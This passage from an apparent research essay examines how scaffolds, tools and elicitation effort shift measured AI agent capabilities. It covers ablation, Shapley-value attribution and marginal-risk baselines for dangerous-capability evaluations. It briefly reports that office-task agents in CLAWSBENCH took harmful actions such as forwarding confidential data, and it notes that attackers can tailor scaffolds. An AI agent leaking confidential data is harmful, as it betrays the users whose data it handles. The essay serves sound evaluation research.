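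These numbers describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, had limited confidence in each one, and did not know how large the combined gain from several enhancements would be. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that agent scaffolds have since become much more complex. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly the gains grow and concluded that the data were insufficient.

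*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025) gives a later estimate for one very important enhancement, training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. It puts the gain at roughly 10, with estimates from 1 to 100. For one pair of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from the training and half from the longer reasoning it made possible. That split assumes that the newer model is just the older one with reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

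### METR's 2024 experiment

Davidson's unit measures the size of a gain but does not separate what the developer has already done from what outsiders could still add. METR tried to separate them in an experiment published in March 2024, using versions of GPT-4 that are long out of date. The experiment had 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, broken servers, web research and two very easy hacking exercises. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

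METR first kept its simplest scaffold and changed the weights. GPT-4 before post-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR then kept the June 2023 weights and improved the scaffold. With the best scaffold, the agent had extra tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step it generated eight possible actions and chose the one that a selector rated highest. It succeeded on 38% (±6 points).

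METR changed one thing at a time, so it could credit about 26 points to OpenAI's post-training and 8 to its own work on the scaffold. Post-training had about as large an effect as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold.

The second gain was not statistically significant. If we treat the two margins of error as independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points, so the experiment does not show that scaffolds make little difference. It also doesn't fully separate the effects of training and scaffolding. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, which might have done better with more work. The selector was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, so the "scaffold" gain includes some training. METR did not run its best scaffold on the untrained model, where the gain might have been larger or smaller.

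METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. If this is right, it weakens the second and third steps of the argument. But METR expected "substantial headroom to remain", and had several reasons to think it had underestimated the gap. It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service, whereas someone with the weights could do much more. OpenAI may also have optimised its models for ordinary tasks like the ones METR used, leaving more room for improvement on dangerous ones.

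Task selection also biased the results in the other direction. METR included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of them, which probably exaggerates the differences between agents at around that level. METR also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simplest scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who picks a well-known scaffold without checking it could create an elicitation gap by accident.

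### The same model at 33% and 62.2%

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect from scaffolding. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. With a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, the model scored about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%, but Pimpale and colleagues do not state its token budget.

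They explain that the top scaffolds tend to use more computing power and to build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example through separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. METR had not used its test tasks to develop its agents, so its scaffolds could not benefit in this way. Some of the 29-point difference might therefore disappear on an unfamiliar kind of task. That is a good reason to credit the model with less general ability, but not necessarily to expect less danger, since an attacker can also tailor a scaffold to one kind of target.

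Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores separately for weak and strong elicitation. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong on SWE-Bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. They think the gap is smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into it. A small gap may only mean that few people have looked for a better setup, which is worrying if few have looked on tests for other dangerous abilities either.

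One published result gives a rough check on the forecast. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials. That score is much closer to the forecast for strong elicitation.

### Did early evaluations miss later gains?

Research from 2025 and 2026 comes close to the retrospective check METR asked for. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual. Scores rose by an average of about 12 points on two difficult tests, FrontierMath (from 1 million to 10 million tokens) and Humanity's Last Exam (from 64,000 to 5 million), but by about one point or less on three tests of software engineering and medicine. Testing with the usual budgets had therefore understated the models' abilities much more in some areas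 than in others. They kept the scaffold simple on purpose, so a better one might have raised scores further.

METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new evaluation software. Most new estimates were within the margins of error of the old ones. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier estimates, but the tasks and the software changed together. Moving to new software is also not the same as trying hard to beat an old score. METR could not re-estimate all 33 models it had estimated before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

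Poor record-keeping is another obstacle. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, without rerunning any of the evaluations. Among the papers whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on. For many of these papers, a later team would struggle to tell whether a higher score came from better elicitation or from an unreported difference in the setup.

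The most direct test would be to give a new team the best current scaffolds and the weights of a model that failed a dangerous capability evaluation in 2025. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Models with published weights would be the easiest to start with, because they remain available.

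## Ablation and the division of credit

METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 left out one combination, the best scaffold with the model before post-training. Crediting 26 points to post-training and 8 to the scaffold therefore assumes that post-training is added first. If the scaffold were added first, the split might have been quite different.

In an ablation, the evaluator removes or replaces one part of a system, holds the rest fixed and measures how the score changes. What the change means depends on which part the evaluator replaced, and with what.

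### Removing tools, scaffolds and models

The smallest ablation removes one part of the scaffold, such as a web browser or a file of notes. The fall in score shows what that part contributes to this model, on these tasks, with the other parts in place. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports several such removals from a scaffold that makes an agent work like a scientist. One version has no lasting record of which mechanisms seem to be at work, another makes no predictions before a test, and a third gets only an overall score instead of detailed feedback.

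An evaluator can also replace the whole scaffold with a minimal loop, which shows how much the extra software contributes in total. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable baseline, Mini-SWE-Agent. It has about 100 lines of code, with one prompt template, one command-line tool, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

Evaluators apply the difference-making reading of "can" when they keep the scaffold and swap in a weaker model. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) compares two systems, each run on two models. One system's risk scores were the same with both models because fixed rules calculated them and the model only wrote the explanation. But the swap also replaced the model that judged the answers, so a difference in quality could come from either the writing or the judging.

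Finally, the evaluator can run the scaffold with no model, or with random choices among the available actions. Random commands will almost never produce a hidden flag, so if the scaffold still solves 15 of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, its built-in scripts are probably solving them. This test would be useful for scaffolds like the one Riegler and colleagues built, which nearly contained the solution. *The Little Scientist* uses a different baseline, a set of one-shot answers that can't build on each other. If the best of these is as good as the full agent's answer, the agent's advantage comes from making many attempts rather than from learning between them.

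### What to hold fixed

Every version needs the same tasks, preferably ones that nobody used while developing the scaffold. Other conditions are harder to keep equal.

Suppose a scaffold spends half its token budget on planning. If the evaluator removes planning but keeps the total budget, the agent has twice as many tokens for acting, and the result shows whether planning is a better use of those tokens than more acting. If the evaluator also removes the tokens that planning used, the result shows what planning adds to a fixed amount of acting. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give opposite answers about whether planning helps.

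Removing a tool may remove something else by accident. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, limited to four steps and 256 new tokens per step. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them. But the tools included the command for submitting an answer, so part of the gap comes from agents having no proper way to answer.

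Removing a part also shortens the prompt. Liu tried to control for this by replacing the real parts with meaningless text of the same length. The padded versions scored 0.031 and 0.024, about as low as agents without tools. These scores don't show how a longer prompt affects an agent that still has its tools. Testing that would require a version with both tools and padding.

The easiest condition to overlook is equal effort. If specialists spend two months fitting a scaffold to a new model and then run an old model in it for an afternoon, the old model's low score partly reflects the lack of fitting. Evaluators should spend about the same effort adjusting the scaffold to each model on practice tasks, even if the two scaffolds end up slightly different.

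### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests an old model and a new one, each in both a thin scaffold (a minimal loop) and a thick one (with extra tools, memory and planning). Each combination gets the same 100 tasks and 2 million tokens per task.

| | Thin scaffold | Thick scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

Upgrading both the model and the scaffold raises the score by 60 points. If the evaluator upgrades the model first, the model adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 40. If the evaluator upgrades the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the model then adds 50. Both calculations are correct, but the model gets credit for a third of the improvement when it is upgraded first and five sixths when it is upgraded second.

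The accounts differ because the two upgrades interact. On its own, the new model is worth 20 points and the thick scaffold 10, so if the effects simply added up, the final score would be 40%. It is actually 70%, and the difference is the interaction:

70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30 points

These 30 points appear only when both upgrades are present. Perhaps the old model can't keep to a long plan, so the planning software is of little use to it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out that running both models in the same scaffold cancels any boost the scaffold gives to both equally. But it doesn't cancel the interaction, so the new model leads by 20 points in one scaffold and by 50 in the other.

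*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that a formula with no interaction between model and scaffold explained 98.9% of the variation in scores among 20 combinations of the two on a software test, although it had 16 adjustable numbers to fit those 20 scores.

An evaluator who wants a single share for each part can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the parts could arrive. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives the formula:

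φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum covers every set S of parts that includes part i. Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the gain over the starting score when the evaluator upgrades only the parts in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins the others in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which this happens. In the example, v(model) = 20, v(scaffold) = 10 and v(both) = 60, and each fraction is one half:

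model: ½ · 20 + ½ · (60 − 10) = 35 points

scaffold: ½ · 10 + ½ · (60 − 20) = 25 points

The shares add up to 60, as they should, but they are less precise than they look. If we treat the four runs as independent, sampling error alone means the interaction could be anywhere from about 14 to 46 points. With two parts, the difference between the shares always equals the difference between the two scores with one upgrade, here 30% and 20%. That 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so 100 tasks aren't enough to be confident that the model contributed more than the scaffold.

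### Why the even split is a convention

Sobolev lists three conditions and states that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. First, the shares must add up to the total, and a part that never contributes must receive nothing. Second, relabelling the parts must not change what each receives. Third, if a problem is the sum of two smaller problems, each part's share must be the sum of its shares in the smaller problems.

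The third condition lets us divide the 60 points into 20 that come from the model alone, 10 that come from the scaffold alone, and 30 that need both. The model and scaffold are interchangeable for those 30 points, so the second condition gives each 15.

We can accept the four scores and still reject these conditions. We could instead divide the 30 points in proportion to what each part achieves alone, which would give the model 40 points in total and the scaffold 20. That rule violates the third condition, but the condition is a requirement about how to assign credit, which no experiment could confirm.

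The division of credit also depends on the starting point the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator starts with no model, and the scaffolds score zero by themselves, the new model gets 50 of the 70 points and the thick scaffold gets 20. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The new model multiplies the score by 3 in the thin scaffold and by 3.5 in the thick one, so there is very little interaction on a ratio scale.

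Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether one cause can contribute more than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that the rival measures give very different results and that it is unclear how to choose between them rationally. In a forest fire, oxygen scores high on a measure of how necessary each cause was, while lightning scores high on a measure of how close each came to being enough on its own. In our example, going back to the old model loses 50 points and going back to the thin scaffold loses 40, so the two upgrades look almost equally necessary, but the model upgrade alone achieves twice as much as the scaffold upgrade alone.

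In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply that degrees of causation give science valuable information, such as which causes deserve attention. Baron and colleagues are also arguing about single events. They find it plausible that general causes differ in strength, so they needn't object to comparing average effects over many tasks. But their point about rival measures still applies to the shares. If an evaluator publishes all four scores, readers can work out whichever share they need.

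Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, prefer a measure based on the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power. It gives equal weight to every combination of the other parts, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added. Before any rescaling, the two methods agree in the two-part example, but they can differ when there are more parts. For tools in Liu's experiment, the Shapley value is 0.177 and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is about 0.16.

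Some papers instead report the share of the variance in scores associated with each factor. In the example, the model accounts for 59% of the variance, the scaffold for 30% and the interaction for 11%. These percentages depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the evaluator included. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* attributes 41.4% of explained variance to models' reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold, but it covers three quite different models and only two fairly simple scaffolds.

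### When removing a part misleads

Removing a part can overstate its importance because developers have tuned the other parts to work with it. If the prompt tells the agent to consult its notes before every step, and the evaluator deletes the notes but not the instruction, the agent will waste steps looking for them. The score then falls by more than the notes were worth. If the developers had never used a notes file, they would have written a different prompt, and the agent might have scored nearly as well.

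Ablation can also understate a part's contribution when another part can substitute for it. Suppose an agent has two tools for searching a network. Removing either one barely changes the score because the agent uses the other. Both tools therefore look unimportant when ablated separately, even though removing both might leave the agent unable to do the task.

In Liu's results, the measured effect of structured reasoning changes sign depending on the agent's other parts. Adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but removing it from the agent with all five parts also lowered the score, from 0.210 to 0.142. These figures come from one run of 100 questions, and none of the 20 largest shifts of this kind was statistically significant after correction, so this reversal may be noise.

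Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by testing combinations of parts and, where practical, retuning the rest of the scaffold after removing a part. Five parts give 32 combinations and ten give 1,024, each of which might need hours of computing. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a design for four parts that tests only 8 of the 16 combinations. The design separates each part's own effect from interactions between pairs, although the evaluator can't tell all of those interactions apart. Two of the parts also relied on the same checking program, so the measured effect of one partly belonged to the other, and no choice of combinations would have fixed that.

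Shapley values can be better than single removals at finding the parts that matter, even though they rest on a convention. *SkillShapley* (2026) compares ways of ranking the steps in an agent's written instructions. Deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than deleting the steps ranked highest by the other methods, including one that scored each step by removing it alone.

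### The marginal-risk baseline

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would let attackers do that they can't do already. The natural baseline is the same scaffold with the best model attackers already have. Dividing credit for past results between the model and the scaffold is of little use for this decision.

If the thick scaffold is public and attackers have the old model, they can already score 20%. Releasing the new model takes them to 70%, so its marginal contribution is 50 points, not the 35 that the Shapley value assigns to it. Now suppose a rival has already published a model that scores 65% in the thick scaffold. The new model's marginal contribution drops to 5 points, while its Shapley share of the improvement over the old model is still 35. Each decision needs a different comparison:

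| Decision | Comparison | Result in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| Release the new model when the thick scaffold is public | New model against old, both in the thick scaffold | 50 points |
| Publish the thick scaffold when the new model is public | Thick scaffold against thin, both with the new model | 40 points |
| Release both together | Both upgrades against neither | 60 points |
| Check whether the agent has reached a fixed capability level | None | A score of 70% |
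| Summarise how much each part contributed to past progress | Average over both orders | 35 and 25 points |

Keeping the scaffold the same can make the baseline too weak, because attackers will choose whichever scaffold suits their model. Over ten runs in Liu's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. An evaluator who used the full scaffold for the baseline would overstate what a better model adds. If the old model in our example could reach 35% in a scaffold fitted to it, releasing the new one would add 35 points instead of 50. So the evaluator should run the same-scaffold comparison first, then give the older model a fair amount of tuning and use its best score as the baseline. The dispute over the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found is partly about such comparisons.

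Attackers also bring their own skills. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend separate tests of the AI system alone, people with ordinary tools such as web search, and people working with the system. Their harmful capability uplift ratio is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it. If people score 4% without AI and 20% with it, the ratio is 5. The ratio is infinite when people can do the task only with AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny. Ratios and differences can rank risks differently. Going from 1% to 5% has the same ratio as going from 15% to 75%, but the first is a gain of 4 percentage points and the second a gain of 60.

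The choice of baseline model matters just as much. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. (Anthropic was one of the six, but it replaced that version of its framework in February 2026.) Williams and colleagues object that companies can't easily measure a rival's capabilities or safeguards, and that some risks grow with the number of users even when the new model is no more capable.

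A baseline that keeps moving can also hide a large increase. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises attackers' score by 5 points over the best model available, the score rises from 20% to 70%, but each release shows an increase of only 5 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and asks developers to state whether they are comparing with the models already available or with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. Comparing with that fixed baseline would show the whole 50-point rise, but the tenth developer couldn't use it to work out what difference withholding one more model would make.

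## Experiments that vary the tools and agent loop

An evaluator needs scores for the same model in more than one scaffold to divide credit by any of these methods. Several teams published such scores in 2026, and their results differ. METR could not detect a difference in performance between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones, while one model's success rate on a test of office work rose from zero to 63% when the scaffold supplied better instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite results in between from tests of software repair, where changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5, 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and nearly 48 for models on one public leaderboard.

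Nearly all the controlled experiments use harmless tasks. The evidence from hacking is less well controlled, because the tests that compare generations of models changed more than the model.

### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

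One scaffold was ReAct, the plain loop that AISI recommends as a baseline. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, then judges the answer and either accepts it or sends the work back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without any tools, then carries out that plan from a fresh prompt.

These were the success rates on the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs that a software defect ended early:

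| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Changing the scaffold changed Opus's score by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6, and by 4 on the easier questions. The structured scaffolds did better without using more tool calls or output tokens. On the harder questions, agents in ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while those in planner-then-executor averaged 6.4 calls and 2,900 tokens.

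The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read, which ended 314 runs, all of Anthropic models in the two structured scaffolds. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out, but leaving them out assumes they would have gone about as well as the others. The error tended to occur after the software had shortened a long record and dropped the web addresses in it, so it may have affected harder questions more often. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

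The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct agents had a web browser that kept its place between steps, while agents in the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Starace considers the comparison between the two structured scaffolds the clean one. Those two differ by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Most of Opus's 28-point gap with ReAct could therefore come from the search tool, or from having a written plan of any kind.

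Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the reasoning the model would normally do itself. If so, the gaps would be smaller in ordinary use.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction. But between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the weakest Anthropic model was again by far the most sensitive. The experiment shows that stronger models are not reliably less sensitive to the scaffold, but it is weak evidence that they are more sensitive.

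The small gaps between scaffolds for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds can't be negative, so random error produces a gap on average even when the scaffolds are equally good. If each scaffold's score had an independent standard error of 3 points, that gap would average about 5 points.

### Commercial scaffolds against METR's own

METR measures most time horizons with general scaffolds that it has not tuned to any one model family. Sceptics asked whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models, would give much longer horizons. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and comparing the results with its earlier measurements on the same task suite.

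The earlier measurement of Opus 4.5 used ReAct, and that of GPT-5 used Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold. In Triframe, copies of the model first advise on strategy, then propose several actions and rate them, and only the highest-rated action is carried out. Preliminary results suggest that, of METR's two scaffolds, each model was measured with the one that worked better for it. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task in either scaffold, and GPT-5 had 16 million.

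METR used a bootstrap to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. It repeatedly drew new sets of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated both time horizons for each set. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is about what a coin toss would give. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant.

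These percentages measure confidence about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is. A result near 50% could come from two identical scaffolds or from a moderate difference that the test was too noisy to detect.

METR also checked whether the commercial products needed more tokens. It calculated what each agent would have scored at smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off as the budget grew, so METR measured its time horizon again with 32 million tokens, and it barely changed.

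Claude Code and Codex might have underperformed for other reasons. Both are built for users who check on the work, and GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR's integrations with both products were also imperfect in places. METR used the general GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version adapted to coding, though it doubts that switching would have more than doubled the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large effect for anyone plotting a trend.

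*What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion with more models. On a pool of 447 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent was less than 2 points across four models. On 45 hard tasks with seven models, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, each came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. So knowing the best scaffold for one model does little to predict the best scaffold for another.

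### Agents that did not know the commands

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) found far larger effects in *CLAWSBENCH*. They built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, and tested six models on 44 tasks with five attempts at each. Twenty of the tasks measure ordinary success. The other 24 tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential data. All six models ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold not tied to any developer.

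Li and colleagues switched two kinds of help on and off. "Skills" are files the agent can open to learn each service's commands. The "meta prompt" gives ten rules for working safely and thoroughly. The models succeeded on 0–8% of the ordinary tasks without either kind of help and 39–63% with both. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 63%, and GPT-5.4 from 1% to 53%.

Li and colleagues call the low baseline "an *information floor*, not a capability floor", because the agents had not been told how to use the tools. Without help, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps, and agents made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. The developers' own scaffolds partly avoided this problem because they have built-in tool definitions. Without added help, GPT-5.4 reached 30% in Codex and Opus 4.6 reached 17% in Claude Code. Once the agents had both kinds of help, the advantage of these scaffolds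 over OpenClaw largely vanished, with differences of 6 points or less.

On the difference-making reading, the documentation looks decisive because removing it takes the score almost to zero, but removing the model would do the same. On the bounded-help reading, documentation is about the easiest help to supply, since anyone can copy it, and it is useful on every task. METR's 2024 guidelines allow a prompt to explain how the tools work, so most failures at this floor would count as spurious under them. The model should therefore get credit for most of what it does with the documentation, and we can learn almost nothing about the model from its near-zero score without it.

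There are two reasons not to give it credit for the whole rise. Li and colleagues refined the instructions on the same tasks they used for scoring, and they regard the gains as an upper limit on what would carry over to new tasks. Missing information may also be only part of the explanation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either kind of help alone raised success to about 55–60%, and adding the other made little difference. The skills contain the commands, so their effect is easy to understand. The meta prompt's effect is more surprising, because its rules mostly concern conduct. Perhaps agents were failing partly because they gave up too early, and any instruction to be thorough kept them going long enough to work out the commands.

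The baseline was also misleading about safety. Models took harmful actions on 0–4% of the tempting tasks in OpenClaw without help, and on 7–23% with full help. The unaided agents seemed safe because they could hardly do anything. An evaluator who tests a model for a dangerous ability with unfamiliar, undocumented tools could get an equally reassuring result for the same reason.

### Why the effects differ in size

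Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their weaker scaffolds. ReAct, as METR uses it, already gives the model working tools, clear instructions and millions of tokens, so Claude Code adds convenience and polish to an agent that can already do the job. The unaided agents in Li's experiment lacked something essential. A scaffold effect of 60 points may therefore reflect an inadequate baseline more than an excellent scaffold.

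The effect of a scaffold also depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. No scaffold can add much if the model already solves nearly everything in a plain loop, and a scaffold that organises the separate steps won't help if the model can't do them. The effect should be largest when the model can do most of the steps but tends to lose track of the task. This would explain why structure hardly helped Opus on Starace's easier questions but helped it so much on the harder ones, although the unequal tools could also explain the gain on the harder questions.

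*Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Its results on whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold change with the scoring threshold. When a task counts as solved at 80% of full marks, stronger models' scores vary much less between scaffolds (average score and variation correlate at −0.73). When only full marks count, the relationship disappears (+0.16). This may be because strong models have little room left to vary on the lenient measure but plenty on the strict one. With only ten models, neither correlation is precise.

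Some of the reported differences are small-sample noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on customer-service tasks and reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 40% and 67% depending on the scaffold. Each score is based on only 15 tasks, so the gap is four tasks. The difference between the best and worst scaffolds was not statistically significant for any of the three models tested. However, ReAct came last with all three, which is more informative than any single gap.

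Studies also differ in what they hold fixed. *MedicalHarness* (2026) is stricter than most, giving every scaffold the same tasks, model version, context window, deadline and set of random seeds. If a scaffold calls the model again to summarise its notes, those calls count towards the budget. Otherwise, an elaborate scaffold could win by making extra model calls.

### Which parts do the work

Experiments that remove one part of a scaffold at a time suggest that the simplest parts can matter most. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) tests agents that carry out physical tasks in two simulated environments. With the full scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 32.2% of tasks in one environment and 43.3% in the other. The scaffold includes a control that intervenes when the agent is stuck, for instance because it keeps looking around and confirming what it has seen without acting.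 Removing this control lowered the success rates by 11.8 and 17.6 percentage points, more than a third of the successes in each environment.

The control may not deserve credit for all of those points. The paper reports that agents also stalled without the scaffold, but that the scaffold's own checks may have made the stalling worse. Some of the gain could therefore come from the control repairing damage done by other parts of the scaffold, and a simpler scaffold might not have needed the control.

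Removing memory lowered the overall success rate only slightly in the first environment, from 32.2% to 30.9%. In the second, it nearly halved the success rate on tasks that depend on remembering earlier observations, from 34.4% to 17.8%. An average over all tasks can hide an effect like that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends judging a memory system mainly on tasks where it had a real chance to return something relevant. A long cyber range is probably such a task, because a password found on the third machine may only be useful on the fifteenth.

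*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a scaffold that learns from its own runs, and suggests that how an agent updates its notes matters as well as whether it has any. The full system averaged 83.09. Removing its memory of past episodes lowered this to 77.34, and removing its map of workflow steps lowered it to 79.50. Keeping both but replacing the tailored rules for updating them with a generic procedure lowered it the most, to 73.38.

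The wording of the main prompt seems to matter less, at least in coding. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a scaffold that began with only a command line. The improved scaffold reached 71.9% on SWE-Bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. The gain came from tools, long-term memory and the software between the model and its tools, and not from the new system prompt on its own. The meta prompt had a large effect in Li's experiment, possibly because those agents started without basic instructions. An agent that already has them may gain little from better phrasing.

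### Scores move more than rankings

A change of scaffold may leave the order of the models much the same even when it shifts every score. Qin, Huang and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, with six base models, which have been through the main training run but not post-training. Base models tend to break down in an ordinary scaffold because they haven't been trained to hold a conversation or call tools. METR ran into the same difficulty with GPT-4 in its 2024 experiment.

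Qin and colleagues therefore adapted two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, so that the model simply continues a written log of someone working at a command line. Each log opens with a few steps from a post-trained model's attempt, which Qin and colleagues checked to make sure they did not give away the solution. If the model repeats itself or submits an answer before changing anything, it gets one hint. They ran each model eight times on SWE-Bench Verified, with these average success rates:

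| Base model | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 37.52% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 39.23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 32.95% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 19.73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 4.00% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 4.67% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places, and the models in each pair have similar scores in both scaffolds. But Qwen3.5-9B's score rises by 11 points, or half its original value, while Qwen3-30B's falls by nearly half. Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, which also found that rankings stayed stable while scores changed.

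Rankings are less dependable when the models are closely matched. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a Claude model solved 36 of 63 command-line tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and a GPT model solved 31. In the DSH scaffold, Claude solved 22 and GPT solved 33. If we treat the four results as independent, it is borderline whether chance alone could explain a reversal this large, and the study included many other pairs in which a reversal could have appeared. But *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a test, so some reversals are probably real.

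In a dangerous capability evaluation, an evaluator with one decent scaffold can often tell which of two models is clearly stronger. But this comparison is not enough to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, because that depends on the score itself. If the threshold were 30% on this test, Qwen3.5-9B would cross it in one scaffold but not in the other.

### From toolkit to model

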